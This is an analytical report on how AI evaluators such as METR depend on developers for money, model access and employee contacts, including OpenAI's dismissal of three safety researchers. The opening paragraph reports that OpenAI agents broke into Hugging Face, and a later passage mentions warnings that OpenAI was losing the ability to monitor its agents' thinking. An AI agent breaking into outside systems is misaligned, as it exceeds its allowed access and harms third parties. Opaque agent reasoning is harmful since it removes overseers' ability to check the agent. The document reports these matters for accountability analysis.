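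METR does not depend on AI companies for money. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI developers, and METR helped investigate. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records about the attack, and METR took no payment for this, according to CNBC (2026). It had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But METR says that developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Even an evaluator that doesn't need a company's money may be unable to work if the company withdraws that access.

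Anthropic chose to pay directly for evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside Anthropic. It said that the work was urgent and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If a developer pays an evaluator directly, the evaluator might lose its contract for criticizing that developer. Pooling would prevent this if several developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the evaluators.

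Thomas would fund the body he proposes through a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would weaken the influence of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It would reduce Google's influence less, because Google both develops frontier models and sells computing power, though Thomas would have Congress set upper and lower limits on the charge.

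Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight might depend so heavily on the large developers for revenue that they would "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft a bill in Congress that would have the government license evaluators, so Freedman was also arguing for his own proposal. California's governor signed two related bills in September, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills.

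#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can also depend on a developer's employees, as a dispute in October showed. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI gave him no written reason and told him only that it objected to how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the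 real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. It gave no details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

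The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, and an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still reveal more than he is allowed to. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers, and that all three had recently expressed alarm about AI in public. Those warnings fit their account, but OpenAI had let them say such things while they worked there.

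Both accounts could also be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly against them because they were critics. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who mishandled similar information but had no dealings with evaluators. The written policy and the messages in question would also help, and OpenAI could show them in confidence to someone both sides trusted.

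The dispute is between one company and its employees, so it isn't evidence that large developers have captured an industry body, but it could make evaluators' work harder. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who can't tell which conversations it allows may avoid evaluators. In the hypothetical case of the late reports, an evaluator would probably have to learn from one of the founder's employees when the first internal message about the break-in went out.
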